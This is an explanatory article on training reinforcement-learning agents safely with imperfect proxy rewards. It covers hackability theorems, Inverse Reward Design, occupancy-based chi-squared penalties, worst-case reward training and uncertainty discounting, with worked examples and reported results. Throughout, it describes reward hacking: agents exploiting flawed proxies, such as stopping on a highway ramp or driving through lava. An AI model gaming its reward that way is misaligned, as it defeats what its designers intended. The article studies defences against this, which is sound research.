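Tests can reveal a fault that nobody knows how to repair, and they will probably miss others, so designers may have to train on a reward they don't fully trust. Several methods try to make this safer by having the agent act cautiously in situations where the reward is most likely to be wrong. They differ mainly in how they identify those situations.

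### Why not use a proxy that no agent can hack?

A pair of proxy and true rewards is hackable if some switch between policies raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every pair is hackable when the agent can choose from all policies, including those that act partly at random. The only exceptions are pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same return, and pairs that rank all policies in the same order. Neither helps a designer, because the proxy would have to be either useless or as good as the true reward. The result still holds when the agent can choose only from policies that already score well on the proxy.

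The result is weaker for a finite list of policies, where some useful pairs of rewards are not hackable. Suppose a robot can do nothing, scratch a patient's itch roughly or scratch it gently, and the proxy gives both kinds of scratching the same return. The returns in this example are invented.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Scratch roughly | 2 | 1 |
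| Scratch gently | 2 | 3 |
| Toss a coin, then do nothing or scratch gently | 1 | 1.5 |

Without the coin toss, the proxy is unhackable because no switch between behaviours raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. This doesn't guarantee the best behaviour, since the robot may still choose rough scratching, which earns the same proxy reward as gentle scratching. Adding the coin toss makes the proxy hackable, because switching from the coin toss to rough scratching raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 and lowers the true return from 1.5 to 1.

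The general result holds for a similar reason. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that situation. An agent that can act at random can adjust these frequencies in tiny steps. Unless the true reward and the proxy rank all policies identically, some small adjustment raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

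The theorem doesn't show that hacking will occur in practice, since a robot that goes from doing nothing to rough scratching never makes the harmful switch. It also treats a loss of a millionth of a point the same as a crash. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative, and chose it because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will pass through. Their result rules out a blanket guarantee for imperfect proxies, but a guarantee could still hold for policies that stay close to known behaviour.

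### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from what the designer intended. In its example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so her reward doesn't account for lava. A robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight through any lava it later encounters.

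Their method treats Alice's formula as evidence about what she wants, gathered in the environment she was thinking about. It assumes that she probably wrote a reward that produces good behaviour there. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava cells on a route. If $w$ is a candidate set of true weights, the probability that Alice would write the reward $\tilde w$ is

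$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}.$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average count of each feature when a robot follows her reward in the training environment, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing rewards. If the robot crosses eight dirt cells and one grass cell there, then

$$w \cdot \tilde\phi = 8\,w_{\text{dirt}} + 1\,w_{\text{grass}} + 0\,w_{\text{lava}}.$$

The lava weight drops out because the training environment has no lava. Alice's reward therefore supports every lava weight equally, and the robot should be as uncertain about that weight after reading it as before.

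The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. In an invented example, it loses 1 point for each cell it crosses. A short route has six cells, two of them lava, and a long route has ten cells, all dirt.

| Extra points per lava cell | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 10 | 14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −26 | −10 |

A robot that maximises its average reward across the plausible reward functions takes the short route over the lava, as it would if the possibility that lava is bad had been left out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot maximise its worst-case reward across those functions, so it takes the long way round. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes this aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little between the plausible reward functions.

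Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. The designer had fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and targets. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed this reward literally, because it allowed for other rewards that penalised lava-like numbers and fitted the training environment equally well.

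The method did worse when the reward used a classifier that sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which hid the unfamiliar sensor readings from the part of the system that estimates uncertainty. Designers who want this protection should therefore give the method the raw readings.

In another version, the robot had two sensors whose readings always matched during training. In the test, one sensor classified lava as a target and the other classified it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors classified as a target.

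These tests are small, and the method is hard to scale up because its inference includes solving a planning problem. It also needs a record of the environment the designer had in mind. If Alice had thought about lava but wrongly rewarded it, the method would count her mistake as evidence that she likes lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer doesn't allow for systematic errors.

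### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues use recorded behaviour to find when a proxy reward can be trusted. Their definition requires a proxy to have a correlation $r$ above zero with the true reward under a reference policy. From this, they calculate the minimum amount by which a new policy improves the true reward, given its proxy reward and how far it has moved from the reference policy.

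They measure that movement with the policy's occupancy measure, $\mu_\pi(s,a)$. This is the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in situation $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting less. The distance between two occupancy measures is the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

Dividing by $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ makes the chi-squared divergence grow quickly when the new policy often does something the reference rarely does. If the reference stops on the highway ramp 1% of the time, a policy that stops half the time has a chi-squared divergence of about 24, and one that always stops has 99. The KL divergences for the same two policies are only 1.6 and 4.6.

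To derive the guarantee, first rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Call the rescaled true reward $Z$ and the rescaled proxy $\tilde Z$. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain is $D = \tilde Z - rZ$. Under the reference policy, $D$ has an average of 0 and a variance of

$$1 + r^2 - 2r \cdot r = 1 - r^2.$$

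Under the new policy, the average of $D$ may be higher, because the policy may have found situations that the proxy overrates. Since $D$ averages 0 under the reference, its average under the new policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[D] = \sum_{s,a} \left(\sqrt{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\,D\right)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\text{ref}}}}\right) \le \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products can't exceed the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The left-hand side equals the proxy gain minus $r$ times the true gain, so rearranging gives

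$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

Both gains are improvements over the reference policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy.

Suppose the proxy gain is 1 and $r = 0.8$, so that $\sqrt{1-r^2} = 0.6$. A policy with a divergence of 1 has a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. For a policy with a divergence of 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25. This policy may still be an improvement, but the formula can't rule out a loss of a quarter of a standard deviation. Improvement is guaranteed only when the divergence is below about 2.8.

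The guarantee is much weaker for poor proxies. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the proxy gain cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so improvement is guaranteed only if a policy's proxy gain is more than $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the largest possible gain at that divergence. This threshold is 60% when $r$ is 0.8, but it rises to 95% when $r$ is 0.3, a level few policies are likely to reach.

### Turning the guarantee into a training method

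Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy to maximise the proxy return minus a penalty, $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The theory recommends setting $\lambda$ to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation. They can't calculate the divergence directly in a large simulator, so they train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. The discriminator's output gives an estimate of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for each step, and the method deducts

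$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}} \cdot \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

from the reward. For the policy that stops on the ramp half the time, stopping is 50 times as common as under the reference, so each stop loses about $10\lambda$. Each merge loses only about $0.1\lambda$.

Developers of language models already use a related penalty, but it compares the two policies' action probabilities in each situation. This can miss large differences in long episodes. Suppose a reference policy has a 1% chance of leaving a safe state at each step and can't return, while the new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is about 0.004 per step, but the new policy stays safe for 50 steps on average instead of 100. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement in general. For a language model writing a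 single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

The table compares the standard penalty, which uses the KL divergence between actions, with the chi-squared penalty on occupancy. The figures are median true returns over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Simulator | Reference policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
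| COVID | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking in all four simulators, where training on the proxy alone had ended below the reference. In the traffic and glucose simulators, it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the tomato grid world, it beat training on the true reward, so the last column is not a strict upper limit. In a separate test with a language model, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94, slightly better than the usual KL penalty at 16.81, while training without a penalty scored 9.16.

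In the glucose simulator, basing the penalty on occupancy instead of actions made a large difference, while the choice between chi-squared and KL divergence made little. In the tomato grid world, the occupancy penalty worked well only with chi-squared, and the KL version scored only 6.86.

These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true return, which designers outside a simulator can't do. The medians can also hide failures. One variant, which used the KL divergence between the situations visited, had a median of −1,340 in traffic but a standard deviation of 22,600, so at least one of its five runs must have gone badly wrong.

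### Training against the worst plausible reward

The 2026 method of Liu and colleagues builds on this definition. They assume only that the true reward has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and they train the agent to do well on the worst reward that meets this condition. This turns training into a contest between the policy and an imaginary adversary that chooses the reward. They solved the adversary's half exactly, which gives a sharper guarantee. Writing $p$ for the proxy gain,

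$$\text{true gain} \ge r p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}.$$

The two guarantees compare as follows when $r = 0.8$ and $p = 1$:

| Chi-squared divergence | Guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues | Guarantee of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Some algebra shows that both formulas reach zero at the same divergence for any $r$ and any positive $p$. The sharper formula therefore guarantees a larger gain in some cases, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement for any policy that had no such guarantee before.

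A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary can then change only the weights, which rules out bizarre rewards. Designers can also inspect the worst-case weights to see which feature the policy neglects.

Liu and colleagues compared their methods with that of Laidlaw and colleagues in the same traffic, COVID, glucose, tomato and language-model tasks, with five training runs per task. The general version had the best worst-case return, and the version with known features did best when the adversary could only change the weights. They also scored the traffic and COVID policies on 1,000 random sets of weights at each of several correlation levels. The general version had the highest average and the least variation over a wide range of these levels. In the language-model task, it had a better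 worst-case return than an ensemble of reward models.

The new methods do well on the worst case partly because they are trained for it. Liu and colleagues describe their policies only as competitive with the earlier ones on the true reward. The worst-case scores also leave out trajectories that enter situations the reference policy never visited, where the reward is least reliable. Liu and colleagues report separately how common those situations were. The results support using these methods when designers don't know which of several rewards is right, but they don't show that the methods usually earn more true reward.

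Choosing $r$ is also difficult. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for COVID and 0.9 for glucose. But a higher assumed correlation gives the adversary fewer harmful rewards to choose from, so worst-case returns at different values of $r$ are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful when the correlation is unknown.

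### Paying less for uncertain rewards

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need a reference policy. It gives a reward less weight when the networks in an ensemble disagree strongly about how much future reward an action will bring, or when people disagree strongly in their ratings of the action.

A simplified, invented version would divide each reward by one plus the two standard deviations:

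| Action | Proxy reward | Disagreement between networks | Disagreement between raters | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Doubtful exploit | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Exploit that everyone overrates | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.3 |

The discount makes the doubtful exploit less attractive than the safe action, but it hardly affects the exploit that everyone overrates.

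Singha tested the method in grid worlds and on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. The nine baselines were standard, conservative and ensemble-based learning algorithms: DQN, Ensemble-DQN, CQL, CPO, TRPO, SAC, EDAC, SUNRISE and PPO. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in the grid worlds. When Singha added 10 to 30% noise to the ratings, the method's safety violations stayed close to zero, while the baselines' violations rose steadily.

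The 93.6% is a best case, and programs simulated the human ratings. None of the nine baselines penalises distance from a reference policy, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method is better than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Singha also proves that the agent's value estimates still converge to a single solution, but not that this solution is safe.

The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where disagreement is greatest. This assumption fails for errors shared by a whole ensemble of reward models, which Eisenstein and colleagues found. It may also fail as training continues. Value networks that all learn from the same flawed reward probably disagree about an exploit at first, because they have little data on it. After thousands of attempts they should all predict its high reward correctly, and their disagreement will fade. In the highway merge, for example, they would all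 come to predict a high reward for stopping on the ramp, because it raises average speed. Disagreement between raters would last longer, but only if some of them recognise the problem.

### What caution costs

The methods based on correlation need a good reference policy. They guarantee only an improvement over the reference, so if the reference causes many crashes, the new policy could still cause nearly as many. Drivers, doctors and existing insulin controllers can supply reasonable references, but there may be none for a robot with a new task.

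The COVID results show how a mediocre reference can limit an agent. The best variant tested reached a return of only −10.2, achieving about a fifth of the improvement that training on the true reward did. The best policy evidently spends much of its time in situations that the reference strategies rarely reach, although part of the gap may come from the doubtful political penalty in that simulator's true reward.

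Designers also need to estimate $r$, which requires some knowledge of the true reward. They could ask experts to score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and compare those scores with the proxy. For a learned reward, Laidlaw and colleagues show that the correlation is at least 0.9 if the average squared error on the reference data is at most 10% of the true reward's variance. But the estimate covers only errors relative to the experts' scores, so a mistake that the experts share would not lower it.

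The divergence is hard to estimate for the behaviour that matters most. If the policy does something the reference never does, the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is infinite, but a discriminator network may estimate it as a modest number. Liu and colleagues found that the original method gave the discriminator too few updates, so its policies still entered situations that the reference never visited. Training the discriminator for longer reduced this. Their bound on the estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. In the COVID and glucose simulators, the discriminator identified no situations that the reference never visited, and they suspect that it may have failed to detect them.

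Caution can also block useful behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as carefully as lava, because it has seen neither before. The chi-squared penalty has the same effect. For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a new policy would improve both rewards but no policy is guaranteed to be an improvement.

Penalizing departures from recorded behavior can even make an agent less safe. If the recordings of ordinary driving contain no emergency stops, the penalty discourages a car from braking hard for a child who runs into the road. Designers could add staged emergencies to the recordings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer about situations it is uncertain about, and they expect such questions to be key to dealing with flawed rewards. One answer about lava would give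 the robot a good reason to avoid it, and one about gold would let the robot collect it.
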